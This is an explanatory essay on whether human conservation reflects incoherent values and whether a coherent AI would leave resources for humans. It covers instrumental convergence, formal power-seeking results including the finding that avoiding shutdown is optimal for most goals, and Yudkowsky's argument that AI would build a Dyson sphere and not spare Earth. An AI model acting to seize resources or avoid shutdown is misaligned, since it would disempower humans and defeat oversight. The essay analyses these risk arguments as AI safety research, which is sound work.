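# Does human conservation depend on incoherent values, and would more coherent AI lack it?

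## What does the argument claim?

Humans drive other species extinct, but they also protect species and habitats that they could exploit for profit. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) find this hopeful, because if humans have left room for whales and antelopes despite having great power over them, an AI system with great power over humans might leave room for humans. One reply is that human restraint is a kind of accident, because people's priorities are too inconsistent for them to exploit resources to the limit. On this view, a more capable AI system would have more consistent priorities, so it would not hold back in the same way.

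The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk. Its update of 3 December 2026 covers 180,090 species and lists 50,633 of them, or 28%, as threatened, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). The share was the same in October 2025, when IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reported 48,646 threatened species out of 172,620, so the higher count mostly reflects the assessment of more species. Recorded extinctions are far fewer, with 873 since 1500, under 1% of the species assessed by then, in the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019). Later updates added more, including 15 animals in July 2026, most of which had died out decades earlier, according to Fräßdorf's *IUCN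 lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (2026). Protected areas covered 17.36% of the world's land and inland waters in August 2026, or 18.45% together with other areas that count as conserved, according to the database behind Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*. For the sea, the figures were 9.81% and 10.03%. Governments agreed in December 2022 to conserve 30% of land and sea by 2030, but the target, as IUCN describes it, includes areas that allow sustainable use of resources, so these coverage figures don't measure how much profit people have given up.

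Whalers killed hundreds of thousands of sei whales in the twentieth century, most of them between the 1950s and the 1970s, when new technology let ships pursue faster species into deeper water (Michel Varona, 2026, *Tachan de la Lista Roja dos especies, pero otras peligran*). Governments banned the hunt across most of the whale's range in the 1970s. The IUCN estimates that the population has grown from about 15,000 mature animals in the mid-1970s to about 45,000 today, which may still be 50 to 70% below its 1956 level (Nitnaware, 2026, *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*). The difficulty of catching sei whales partly protected them before the 1950s, but only the later bans count as restraint, because governments forbade a hunt that ships were able to carry out.

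People can also show restraint before anyone has taken anything. Fräßdorf reports that 125 of the 201 assessed mollusc species found only at deep-sea hydrothermal vents face extinction, and that planned seabed mining directly threatens their habitat. More than 30 deep-sea species are in no such danger because they live in marine reserves that ban mining. One of them, the small ornamented snail *Provanna exquisita*, lives only in a wildlife refuge in the Pacific, according to The Namibian's *Species' ingenious survival strategies no match for human destruction*. Nobody has shown that a mine in the refuge would be profitable, but the rule bans mining either way, and the question is why people make such rules.

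### The five steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans could take far more from other species than they do.
2. Inconsistency in their priorities holds them back, and not a settled view of how much other species are worth.
3. More capable agents become more coherent, meaning that their preferences fit together better.
4. A coherent agent has no restraint of this kind.
5. Human conservation is therefore no evidence that a more capable AI system would spare humans.

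The steps come from a debate spread over essays and comment threads, and not all of the contributors accept the whole argument. Much of the material for steps 2 to 4 is in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of weak points in the case for existential risk from AI. Grace observes that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Only a coherent agent, one that applies a single evaluation to everything, would take every such opportunity. Grace illustrates this with a range of devices for keeping a room at 68 degrees. A thermostat is at one end, a device that also works the windows is further along, and a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to control the room's temperature is at the far end. Humans fall somewhere in between. No physical agent reaches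 the far end, because computing the best action in every situation is intractable. Coherence is therefore a matter of degree, and step 3 concerns movement along the range.

On step 3, Grace accepts that an incoherent agent has some reason to become more coherent, because it could then better satisfy its own preferences. The usual demonstration is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own preferences. How fast a given system would respond to that pressure is an empirical question. Grace describes a machine built from very many if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house and has no tendency to become anything else.

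Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* discusses the hope that step 5 is meant to defeat. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superhuman AI, imagines an objector who points out that humans have not killed all the cows. Part of Soares's answer, which concerns step 1, is that humans do not yet know how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful to them, and that the number of cows may collapse once laboratories can grow meat. On that account, cows are in the same position as sei whales were before there were fast whaling ships. The objector then points out that horses are still around, though they have outlived most of their economic use. Soares agrees, and explains that some humans care about horses and like having them around.

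That answer does not involve inconsistency. Soares attributes the survival of the remaining horses to a conservation value, or something close to one, meaning a preference, held for its own sake, that other species continue to exist whether or not they are useful. Soares doubts that an AI system would have a comparable preference about humans. This reason for pessimism differs from the five steps, and the difference matters if engineers do manage to build an AI system that cares about humans. Soares grants that such a system would not kill them, provided that it preferred having them around to whatever else it could make from the same matter. Someone who relied on step 2 to explain all such restraint would have less reason for reassurance, because the caring might be another inconsistency that greater coherence would remove.

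Commenters on the essay appealed to coherence on both sides of the argument. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that preferences form in messy ways, that most minds probably don't have very coherent and simple preferences, and that an AI system could plausibly care a little about the civilization that made it in many different ways. Another commenter expected a more coherent AI system to have more fixed values and to satisfy them so thoroughly that acting on a slight concern for "something about humans" would no longer keep humans alive and well. This second comment is close to steps 3 and 4, but it attributes the danger to how hard the agent pursues a slight concern, not to the loss of that concern.

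Step 4 has a weak and a strong reading. Let *slack* be the room for restraint that exists because an agent pursues its goals inconsistently. On the weak reading, a fully coherent agent has no slack, which is true by definition. It may still show restraint for other reasons, such as a goal that favours leaving something alone. On the strong reading, coherence removes restraint of every kind. This is true of a resource maximizer, an agent that always prefers to have more resources for its own use and gives no weight to leaving any for others. The weak reading is enough for step 5 if step 2 is true, because if all human restraint comes from slack, we can learn nothing about agents without slack by watching humans. The further conclusion that a coherent AI system would take everything requires the strong reading. Grace thinks that maximizing a utility function leads quickly to an interest in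 controlling everything for many such functions, but allows for exceptions.

The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2. If people spare species because they have weighed them against other goods and judged them worth the sacrifice, a coherent agent with the same priorities would spare them too.

### A small example of coherence

A landowner can leave a marsh whole, drain half of it for pasture, or drain all of it. Left whole, the marsh earns nothing and supports ten breeding pairs of bitterns, a kind of wetland heron. Half drained, it would support six pairs and earn $12,000 a year. Fully drained, it would support none and earn $18,000 a year. The landowner likes both money and bitterns, and treats one pair as worth $2,000 a year. At one point for each $1,000, the options score as follows.

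| Option | Income (points) | Bitterns (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it whole | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Drain half | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Drain all | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The rule that produces the last column is a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. An agent is coherent if its preferences can be represented as maximizing the expected value of one such function. The word "expected" covers choices under risk. Suppose a court case is equally likely to end in an order to drain the whole marsh or an order to leave it alone. Going to court is then worth the average of 18 and 20, which is 19. A coherent landowner with these values would settle out of court to keep the marsh whole, but would go to court rather than drain it all voluntarily. The landowner doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as the choices fit some set of numbers like these.

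Incoherence is any failure of this fit. Two requirements matter most here. Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C.

### What "inconsistent priorities" can mean

The landowner in the example has two values that pull in opposite directions, drains half the marsh, and is perfectly coherent. A third value, such as the pleasure of duck shooting, would add a column to the table and change nothing else. A person can have many values without their being inconsistent. Protecting one wetland and ploughing up another isn't necessarily inconsistent either, since the wetlands may differ in what they contain and what they would earn. The landowner's restraint doesn't come from slack, so better reasoning would not remove it, though a higher price for pasture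 might.

A gap in preference is a failure of completeness. A second landowner, for example, cannot say whether the bitterns or the money matter more, and prefers neither the whole marsh nor the half-drained one. This differs from indifference. If draining half the marsh brought in an extra $500, an indifferent landowner would choose to drain, but a landowner with a gap would still have no preference. People in this position often leave things as they are, so a marsh that nobody can bring themselves to put a price on may last a long time. This kind of inconsistency fits step 2 best. The same hesitation also protects a pasture that somebody drained a century ago and could now flood again.

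Cyclic preferences violate transitivity. A third landowner prefers the whole marsh to the half-drained one, because the birds matter more than a moderate income, and prefers the half-drained marsh to the fully drained one, because it keeps most of the birds. But when choosing between the whole marsh and the fully drained one, the landowner is swayed by the $18,000 and prefers to drain everything. The landowner has a reason for each preference, but no one can assign numbers to the three options that match all three preferences. The marsh's final state depends on the order in which the choices come up.

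Preferences can also reverse over time. In January, the people of a fishing village would rather catch 150 tonnes in July, after the fish have spawned, than 100 tonnes in June. In June, with the fish in the bay, they prefer the 100 tonnes, though they have learned nothing new about the stock or the market. They act against their own plan, and the fish are worse off. Changing a preference in response to new information is not incoherent. Governments that allowed the killing of sei whales in the 1960s and banned it in the 1970s, for example, may have learned how few were left.

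Some answers depend on how the question is worded. A voter says yes to protecting the county's last ten pairs of bitterns but no to closing the marsh to grazing, even though both questions describe the same outcome, with the same cost and the same effect on the birds. Whoever drafts the ballot therefore decides what happens to the marsh by choosing the wording. The voter's answers imply two different values for the same outcome, whereas a utility function would have to give it one.

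Conflict between people differs from all of these, because every person involved may be coherent. Suppose three council members rank the options for a public marsh. The first ranks whole above half-drained above drained. The second ranks half-drained above drained above whole. The third ranks drained above whole above half-drained. In pairwise votes, whole beats half-drained, half-drained beats drained, and drained beats whole, each by two to one. The council's preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is coherent, a result known as the Condorcet paradox. Much of the apparent inconsistency in national conservation policy may arise this way, or from bargains between groups that want different things. Making each person more coherent would not end it, nor would making each AI system more coherent if there were many with different goals, which is one of the futures Grace describes.

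### The test for step 2

Step 2 is a causal claim, so examples of people being inconsistent are not enough to support it. People who protect forests are also sometimes tired, but that does not show that fatigue protects forests. The claim implies that people would spare fewer species if they were made consistent but kept the same knowledge, technology, wealth and, as far as consistency allows, values. Nobody has observed this situation. If people would spare fewer species in that situation, slack accounts for the share of human conservation that would be lost. The full argument, in which conservation is no evidence at all, holds only if nearly all conservation would be lost.

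The test distinguishes slack from three other reasons people might leave a species alone: they cannot yet catch it, they value conserving it more than the gain from catching it, or they have a surplus, meaning resources beyond what they need for their most pressing goals. In each of these three cases, people would still leave the species alone if their inconsistencies were removed.

The test is harder to apply than to state, because there is usually more than one way to make a person consistent, and coherence doesn't determine which to choose. The third landowner's cycle has three links, and reversing any one of them gives an equally coherent ranking. Reversing the preference for draining everything over leaving the marsh whole puts the whole marsh first. Reversing the preference for whole over half-drained puts the half-drained marsh first. Reversing the preference for half-drained over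 drained puts the drained marsh first, and the bitterns lose all of it. Similarly, the village could become consistent by keeping to its January plan or by no longer pretending to have one, and the voter could settle on either answer.

Some repairs fail to make an agent more coherent. Grace gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and tries to correct this by valuing them the same as pears. Bananas, oranges and pears are now equal, but apples still rank above bananas and below pears, so the agent is as incoherent as before. Grace guesses that failed repairs are rarer than successful ones.

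Making people consistent is also different from changing what they want. In the exchange with Christiano, Soares suggests that humans who decided to preserve the environment might well also alter it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. Such people might protect every species on the Red List but leave few of them living as they do now. That result requires reflection, in which an agent revises its values in light of argument, knowledge and its other values, rather than just the removal of a cycle or a gap. Reflection could leave a person caring either more or less about other species.

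So whether incoherence helps or harms conservation depends on which of people's conflicting preferences is stronger, how often hesitation keeps a forest standing rather than a sawmill running, and whether more lapses spare animals than kill them. A defender of step 2 has to show that incoherence favours restraint on balance. If clear thinking would have led a landowner to drain a marsh, that is an instance of slack, but if it would have led a village to let the fish spawn, that is a counterexample.

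## Must a coherent agent take every resource it can?

Coherence requires an agent's preferences to fit together but doesn't limit what they are about. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has therefore argued that coherence alone does not make an agent pursue goals in the relentless way that people fear. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains that any complete history of an agent's actions perfectly maximizes at least one utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to every other. A robot that lies on the ground twitching is therefore as coherent as one that strip-mines a continent, provided that it prefers exactly those twitches.

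Even the landowner with circular preferences about the marsh passes this test. The cycle exists only if "the half-drained marsh" counts as one outcome regardless of the alternative. If "half-drained, when it could have stayed whole" and "half-drained, when it could have been fully drained" are different outcomes, the three choices no longer conflict. So coherence rules out very little until somebody decides how finely to divide outcomes, and the formal work on resource-seeking depends on the same decision.

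Shah's argument logically refutes the strong reading of step 4, on which coherence removes every kind of restraint, but it is weaker evidence about what coherent agents would be like in practice. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, because agents who become coherent will mostly end up as less conflicted versions of what they already were. In Grace's example, a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin.

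If Grace is right, twitching robots will be rare, but an agent that began with a muddled regard for marshes would probably end up placing a definite value on them rather than none at all. How much marsh it left intact would depend on that value, and on how the value changed as marshes became scarce.

### An example with four utility functions

In this illustrative example, an agent controls R units of some resource, such as land, and divides them between its own use, x, and wild nature, n, so that x + n = R. It gains from every extra unit of its own use. It has one of four utility functions, all of which make it coherent.

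With the first, x + cn, each unit of nature is worth a constant c, which is less than 1. When the agent converts a unit to its own use, it gains 1 and loses c. This is a net gain however little nature remains, so n ends at 0.

The second is x + b ln(n), where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as n grows. When n units of nature remain, one unit more or less is worth about b/n. The agent converts land as long as b/n is less than 1 and stops when n equals b. That amount doesn't depend on R, so the agent leaves b units of nature however rich it becomes.

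In the third, a ln(x) + b ln(n), the agent's own use also matters less as it grows, because the next unit is worth a/x. The agent does best when a/x equals b/n, the value of the next unit left to nature. Nature then gets the share b/(a+b) of the total, however large the total is.

The fourth, x + b ln(1+n), resembles the second but differs near zero. For the second agent, the next unit of nature is worth b/n, which grows without limit as n approaches zero, so that agent always leaves some. For the fourth, it is worth b/(1+n), which never exceeds b. If b is 1 or less, even the last unit of nature is worth no more than the same land in use, so the agent leaves none. If b is more than 1, it leaves n = b − 1.

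| Utility function | Left for nature | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.9n | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x + 20 ln(n) | b | 20 | 20 |
| 80 ln(x) + 20 ln(n) | bR/(a+b) | 20 | 2,000 |
| x + 20 ln(1+n) | b − 1 | 19 | 19 |
| x + 0.9 ln(1+n) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that a bird needs 15 units to keep a viable population. It survives in the three rows where nature gets something and dies out in the other two. A large predator that needs 50 units does worse. At R = 100 none of these agents leaves enough for it, and at R = 10,000 only the agent with logarithms on both sides does. Even that may come too late. If the agent grew from 100 units to 10,000, the predator died out while it was still poor, and the 2,000 units are then a large reserve with no predators in it. (The example also leaves out regrowth, which matters for fish and forests and which economists' models of harvesting include.)

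An agent might instead value the predator's survival but not wild land in general. If survival were worth as much to it as using 60 units itself, it would leave exactly the 50 units the predator needs and take the rest. If survival were worth only 40 units, it would leave none.

Even when it holds back, each agent applies one evaluation to everything and takes every unit worth taking. How much an agent cares about nature is a poor guide to how much it leaves. The first agent values wild land at nine-tenths of its own use and destroys all of it. An agent with the utility function x + ln(n) cares far less by most measures, yet leaves one unit. The difference is whether each unit of nature becomes more valuable to the agent as nature becomes scarcer. The landowner with the bitterns stopped halfway for a similar reason, because using the second half of the marsh would have brought in less money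 than the first and destroyed more birds.

### Goals that run out

Every agent in the example has an open-ended goal, one that more resources always advance at least a little. But according to Grace, an agent has little interest in controlling everything if its utility function is easy to satisfy completely or concerns only the near future.

Suppose an agent wants a room kept at 68 degrees, needs 50 units of resources to do it, and gains nothing from having more. With 10,000 units in reach, it has no use for 9,950 of them. It is indifferent to what happens to those units, and would flood a valley if that were slightly easier than leaving it alone. But because it has no competing use for them, even a very weak conservation value would lead it to preserve them. If it valued each unit of nature at 0.001, it would leave all 9,950 alone, whereas the first agent in the table left nothing at a value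 of 0.9.

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024), a philosopher's study of what an agent with unknown desires would do, gives an example of a near-term goal. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology first, since that would delay the milk.

Uncertainty makes satiable goals less safe than they look. The agent with the warm room can never be sure that the heating won't fail, so it could keep adding spare boilers, sensors and guards. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes such agents as "easy to please" because they find most outcomes nearly as good as possible. They want power particularly for protection against the few bad outcomes. But each extra boiler removes less risk than the one before, so a conservation value too weak to outweigh the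 first boiler can still outweigh a later one. Whether an agent would keep a satiable goal while rewriting itself is a separate question.

### One open-ended goal among a hundred

An agent with many goals might have a mixture of both kinds. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), a co-founder of the institute where Soares works, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that one goal that can always use more resources would be enough to keep such an agent seeking them. He reasons that a utility function covering everything in an agent's picture of the world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. If training gives an AI system an uncontrolled utility function with a hundred pieces, then probably at least one piece covers enough of the world that the system can always do a little better by spending "one more erg of energy". Yudkowsky thinks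 this is enough to make the system want a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the whole Sun.

Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how likely any one piece is to be open-ended, but the chance doesn't need to be high. If each of the hundred pieces had an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one would be open-ended is 99.4%, and at 1% it is still 63%. The weak point is the premise about simplicity, because it concerns what training will produce, and comparing the length of two formulas can't settle that. Grace guesses that current training produces something more like a large set of reflexes than a maximizer.

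The same arithmetic would support Christiano's suggestion that an AI system might care a little about its makers if each piece were as likely to include some care for living things as to be open-ended. With a hundred pieces and a 5% chance for each, such care would almost certainly turn up somewhere. But care is probably less likely than open-endedness, because a goal about nearly any subject can be open-ended, while care for humans or whales is one subject among a vast number. Yudkowsky makes this point about money. If the billionaire Bernard Arnault gave away $170 billion at random, $77 at a time, the money would run out in fewer than three billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible gifts.

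Even if one piece is open-ended, an agent may still leave some resources. In the example, own use is open-ended in all four functions, yet the amount the agents leave ranges from nothing to a fifth of everything. Each additional unit is worth a fixed amount to an open-ended goal, so the agent gives that goal every unit worth less than this to its other goals, and none worth more.

An agent with an open-ended goal leaves nothing for nature if no other part of its utility function values nature, or if one does but a unit left to nature is always worth less than a unit spent on the open-ended goal, as with x + 0.9n and x + 0.9 ln(1+n). It leaves a fixed amount if every unit spent on the open-ended goal is worth the same and nature's value rises above that level as nature becomes scarce, as with x + 20 ln(n). Suppose the agent also has ninety-nine satiable goals that need one unit each, and it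 values meeting each of them more than spending another unit on the open-ended goal. At R = 100, the satiable goals get 99 units and the open-ended goal gets 1. At R = 10,000, they still get 99, and the open-ended goal gets 9,901. If one of the ninety-nine is to preserve a particular marsh, the marsh is safe in both cases, but most of what surrounds it is not. Nature gains as the agent's resources grow only if each additional unit spent on the open-ended goal is worth less than the last, as in the function with two logarithms.

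Yudkowsky mainly argues against people who expect superintelligent systems to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, the same fraction as $77 out of Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to give someone $77, and a system that left a gap in its shell of collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less energy for its other goals. Yudkowsky accepts that it might leave the gap if it had some fondness for something on Earth that needs sunlight. The first function in the example supports his argument, since n is 0 at any value of R.

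If the agent's utility is logarithmic in both its own use of sunlight and nature's share, however, the size of the Sun's output does matter. Nature's share would equal all the light that now reaches Earth even if the agent gave nature only about one two-billionth of the weight it gave its own use. The agent might prefer to use that light for some other kind of nature, but giving up that much light would no longer be an obstacle to sparing Earth. Yudkowsky's conclusion that an indifferent system would not spare Earth is therefore sound, but it doesn't settle what a slightly caring system would do.

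Goals can also conflict without being about nature. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they compete if either project might fail for lack of energy. Wild animals compete in the same way with any open-ended project that could use their land.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that arguments of this kind move too quickly from what would help an agent to what it would do. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. The objection holds for an agent that has such values strongly enough. Thorstad accepts this condition and asks for evidence that AI systems would fail it badly, either by giving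 far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment or through what Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", in which the gains on some other goal outweigh the loss from that disempowerment.

Swamping is a danger even with some of the agents that leave nature a fixed amount. The agent with x + 20 ln(1+n) values its 19 units of nature as much as about 60 units of its own use. It would never clear them just to use the land, but it would clear them all to reach ore worth 100 units. The agent with x + 20 ln(n) would refuse any finite offer for the last of its wild land. The two agents leave nature almost the same amount in ordinary circumstances, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other until the ore was found.

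### What formal models say about seeking resources

So far the goals have been chosen by hand. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would still seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Several researchers have tried to find out whether it holds for coherent agents in general.

The model closest to the example is by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a universe divided into regions, where the agent wants certain regions to be in certain states and can collect resources from one region to use in another. A highly capable agent nearly always strips a region it is indifferent to, provided that it gains more resources than it uses to extract them. It leaves humans alone only if its utility function places value on the state of the regions where they live. Indifference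 corresponds to c = 0 in the first function. The result is strong for indifferent agents, but the indifference is an assumption, and the model can't show how common it would be.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues study which actions are best for most goals, so that they don't have to choose goals by hand. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Roughly, they take a set of rewards attached to the states of a small world and shuffle them among the states in every possible way. If one move leads to more options than another, it is the best move under at least as many shuffles as the other. Being shut down leaves an agent in a single state forever, so avoiding shutdown is best under most shuffles. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

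Thorstad replies with a variation that replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, each a different way of counting sheep. The agent can move around within the network but never leave it. The theorem now favours going in and staying there. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much alike, then the number of states was a poor guide to behaviour in the original case too. Thorstad also notes that power in this sense is equally useful to an agent that wants to save the whales.

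Gallow makes fewer assumptions about the world and treats the desires of an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, as a random draw. Each possible world gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are each as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, and so is as likely to prefer draining a marsh as leaving it alone.

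With three or more options, Gallow shows that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, if we also assume that the numbers follow the same bell curve. The expected utility of a risky act is an average over many worlds, and averages of independent numbers tend to lie near the middle. The value of an act with one certain result isn't averaged, so it varies more, and the act is more often the best option and also more often the worst. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its results, adding them up and taking the square root. A certain result scores 1, and four equally likely results score 0.5. The lean can be slight. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia picks them 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

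In decisions with several stages, Gallow finds that Sia tends to favour acts that leave more choices for later and, in many cases, acts that preserve its present desires. If a different prize is on offer each day and taking one ends the game, Sia will probably wait on the first day, because all but one of its possible plans begin with waiting. But more choices need not mean more safety or more resources. If surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice and declining to play ends the game, the same bias favours playing. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

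Tarsney defends more of the original claim. In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each). If one choice leaves open everything that another does, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that choice widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that gaining money, energy or computing power comes close to widening the range this way, because these resources help with almost any goal, but admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

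Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then the ranking fails. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. In a version of the proof with four outcomes, one option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should choose the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3, so neither option is more powerful for both agents.

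The exception is an agent within reach of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney expects most expected utility maximizers to find such power tempting, unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. Tarsney thinks the general result may be of little use for prediction in a world of many rival powers, like the present one.

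Gallow and Tarsney differ about resources partly because they describe outcomes differently. For Tarsney, several paths can lead to the same outcome, so an agent with extra energy can still reach everything it could reach before. Gallow thinks real decisions are better described by giving each act its own set of possible worlds, which allows Sia to care about how a result came about. A future in which Sia took the marsh then always differs from one in which it left the marsh alone, so taking the marsh rules out every future in which it was left alone. This describes extinction fairly well, but it also allows preferences as peculiar as the twitching robot's, and if training makes AI systems care mainly about end results, Tarsney's description will fit them better. Both start from random goals because they want to know what follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals. Tarsney doesn't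 claim that the goals of real AI systems would be anything like random, and Gallow calls for empirical work on what those goals are likely to be.

Apart from the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, these results mostly concern how much an agent would try to control (R in the example), not how it would divide what it controls. Tarsney points out that power need not come at anyone's expense: if four friends order a pizza and each would give way to any of the others, all four have complete power over the toppings. Control of land is harder to share, but controlling a marsh still differs from draining it. An agent that wants to keep its options open has reason to acquire the marsh but not to drain it yet, since it can't bring back an extinct species. An agent that wanted to protect whales would also have good reason to seek control of the whaling fleet.

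## Are people's preferences about saving species inconsistent?

The survival of a rare bird has no market price, so economists who want to compare it with the value of timber or oil ask people what they would pay for it. Their main method is the contingent valuation survey. An interviewer describes a change, such as the felling of a wood, explains how people could pay to prevent it, and asks either the most they would pay or whether they would pay a stated amount. In a related method, the choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between packages that differ in several features, including cost. Researchers can use these surveys to test on individuals the claim in step 2 that inconsistent priorities are what hold people back.

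Someone who offers nothing for a wood, or who would not sell it at any price, may have strange but coherent preferences. Survey answers suggest incoherence when they change with the wording of the question, when a person agrees to a high price after refusing a lower one for the same thing, or when a person's choice contradicts a principle they have just stated.

Most surveys can't show directly whether a person's answers are inconsistent, because each respondent sees only one version of the question. Researchers assign the versions at random and compare the groups, which can mislead. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 120 data sets from 51 articles, most of them about public goods, in which people said yes or no to a single price. The share saying yes should fall as the price rises, but it rose in 22% of the comparisons between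 prices. Chance could explain many of these reversals, because the groups averaged only 71 people per price. If 35% of the public would accept one price and 30% would accept the next higher price, two groups of 71 would show a larger share accepting the higher price about a quarter of the time by chance.

### A wood without a price

In *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, Spash and Hanley (1994) surveyed 125 students at the University of Stirling and 198 people in the street about Crannoch Wood, a remnant of Scotland's ancient pine forest where pine martens and capercaillies live. They asked respondents to imagine that loggers were about to clear the wood and that only donations to a trust could save it. Respondents stated the most they would give as a one-time donation, and those who offered nothing chose a reason. Everyone was then asked whether wild animals, plants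 and trees, or ecosystems, depending on the respondent's group, have a right to protection, and if so, whether that right holds regardless of the cost to society.

The students offered £15.42 on average and the public £8.01. Of the 198 members of the public, 148 said that the right holds whatever the cost. Of those 148, 102 named a sum they would pay and 46 refused to pay. Thirty-one of the 46 refused because they thought the law should protect biodiversity without anyone having to donate. Hardly anyone gave lack of interest as the reason for offering nothing.

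Spash and Hanley conclude that the 46, about a quarter of the sample, put wildlife before money and would accept no trade-off between the two. They treat the other 102 as unreliable, because people who really put wildlife first should have offered everything they owned, or at least everything above what they needed for a minimum standard of living.

The 102 may be less confused than that suggests. Someone can believe that society must protect a wood at any cost and still regard £8 as a fair personal share, just as someone can believe that every child should go to school whatever it costs and give £8 to a school's appeal. Spash and Hanley suggest that such people might vote for a law against any further loss and, where there is no such law, pay something towards preventing it. But the interviewer had said that only donations could save the wood, so anyone who believed this and held the principle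 strictly should have given more. To become consistent, these people could either keep the principle and pay much more, or keep to £8 and admit that they put a low price on the wood.

For the 46, it is clearer that consistency would have made the wood safer. Under the terms of the question, their refusal to pay would have let the loggers in, while acting on their stated ranking would have meant paying. They may simply have rejected the story about donations, in which case they were consistent all along. The survey's average also counts their refusals as £0, so a government that relied on it would treat some of the wood's firmest defenders as if they didn't care about it.

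An earlier American survey by Stevens and colleagues, which Spash and Hanley discuss, covered bald eagles, wild turkeys, coyotes and salmon. About 70% of respondents gave answers that fitted neither ordinary trade-offs nor an absolute priority for wildlife. Of the rest, 80% gave answers that fitted the absolute priority. If those figures are right, inconsistent preferences are common, but the survey doesn't show whether people would protect more or less wildlife if they resolved the inconsistencies.

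### Putting wildlife first

A person gives one value lexical priority over another when no amount of the second makes up for a loss of the first. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Such preferences are not contradictory, though economists often regard them as unrealistic or irrational.

Suppose the owner of the marsh described earlier prefers more bitterns to any amount of money and uses income only to break ties. The owner then ranks the whole marsh (ten pairs) first, the half-drained marsh (six pairs) second and the drained marsh last. These preferences are complete, transitive and stable over time, and the owner's refusal to trade birds for money follows from them.

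Lexical priority does violate continuity, a further requirement of expected utility. Continuity requires, roughly, that anything an agent wants is worth a small enough risk of a much worse outcome. The violation doesn't affect the choice between the three options above. A utility function that gives 20 points for each pair of bitterns and 1 point for each $1,000 scores them at 200, 132 and 18, which is the order the owner wants. Income never adds more than 18 points, so a single pair always outweighs it. The difference appears when the owner has to weigh risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing one pair lowers the expected score by 0.02 points, the same as losing $20, so an owner with this utility function would take the chance for $25, while an owner with a strict lexical priority would refuse it even for $18,000.

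An owner who would refuse every such risk is therefore incoherent by the strict definition. This fault is different from a cycle in preferences or a change of mind, and the owner could fix it by replacing the absolute priority with a very heavy weight. The owner would still keep the marsh whole and would change only their attitude to small risks, so very little of their restraint depends on the incoherence. Whether anyone could exploit an owner who kept the absolute priority is a separate question.

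Absolute principles don't always favour wildlife, since another person might give the same priority to a landowner's right to drain the marsh. They also don't settle every choice. If the pine martens in Crannoch Wood began to eat the eggs of its last capercaillies, someone who believed every wild animal had an absolute right to protection would have no way to choose between them. Filling that gap in the person's preferences would decide which animals survived, but it wouldn't make the person care any less about animals.

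### How firm are the refusals?

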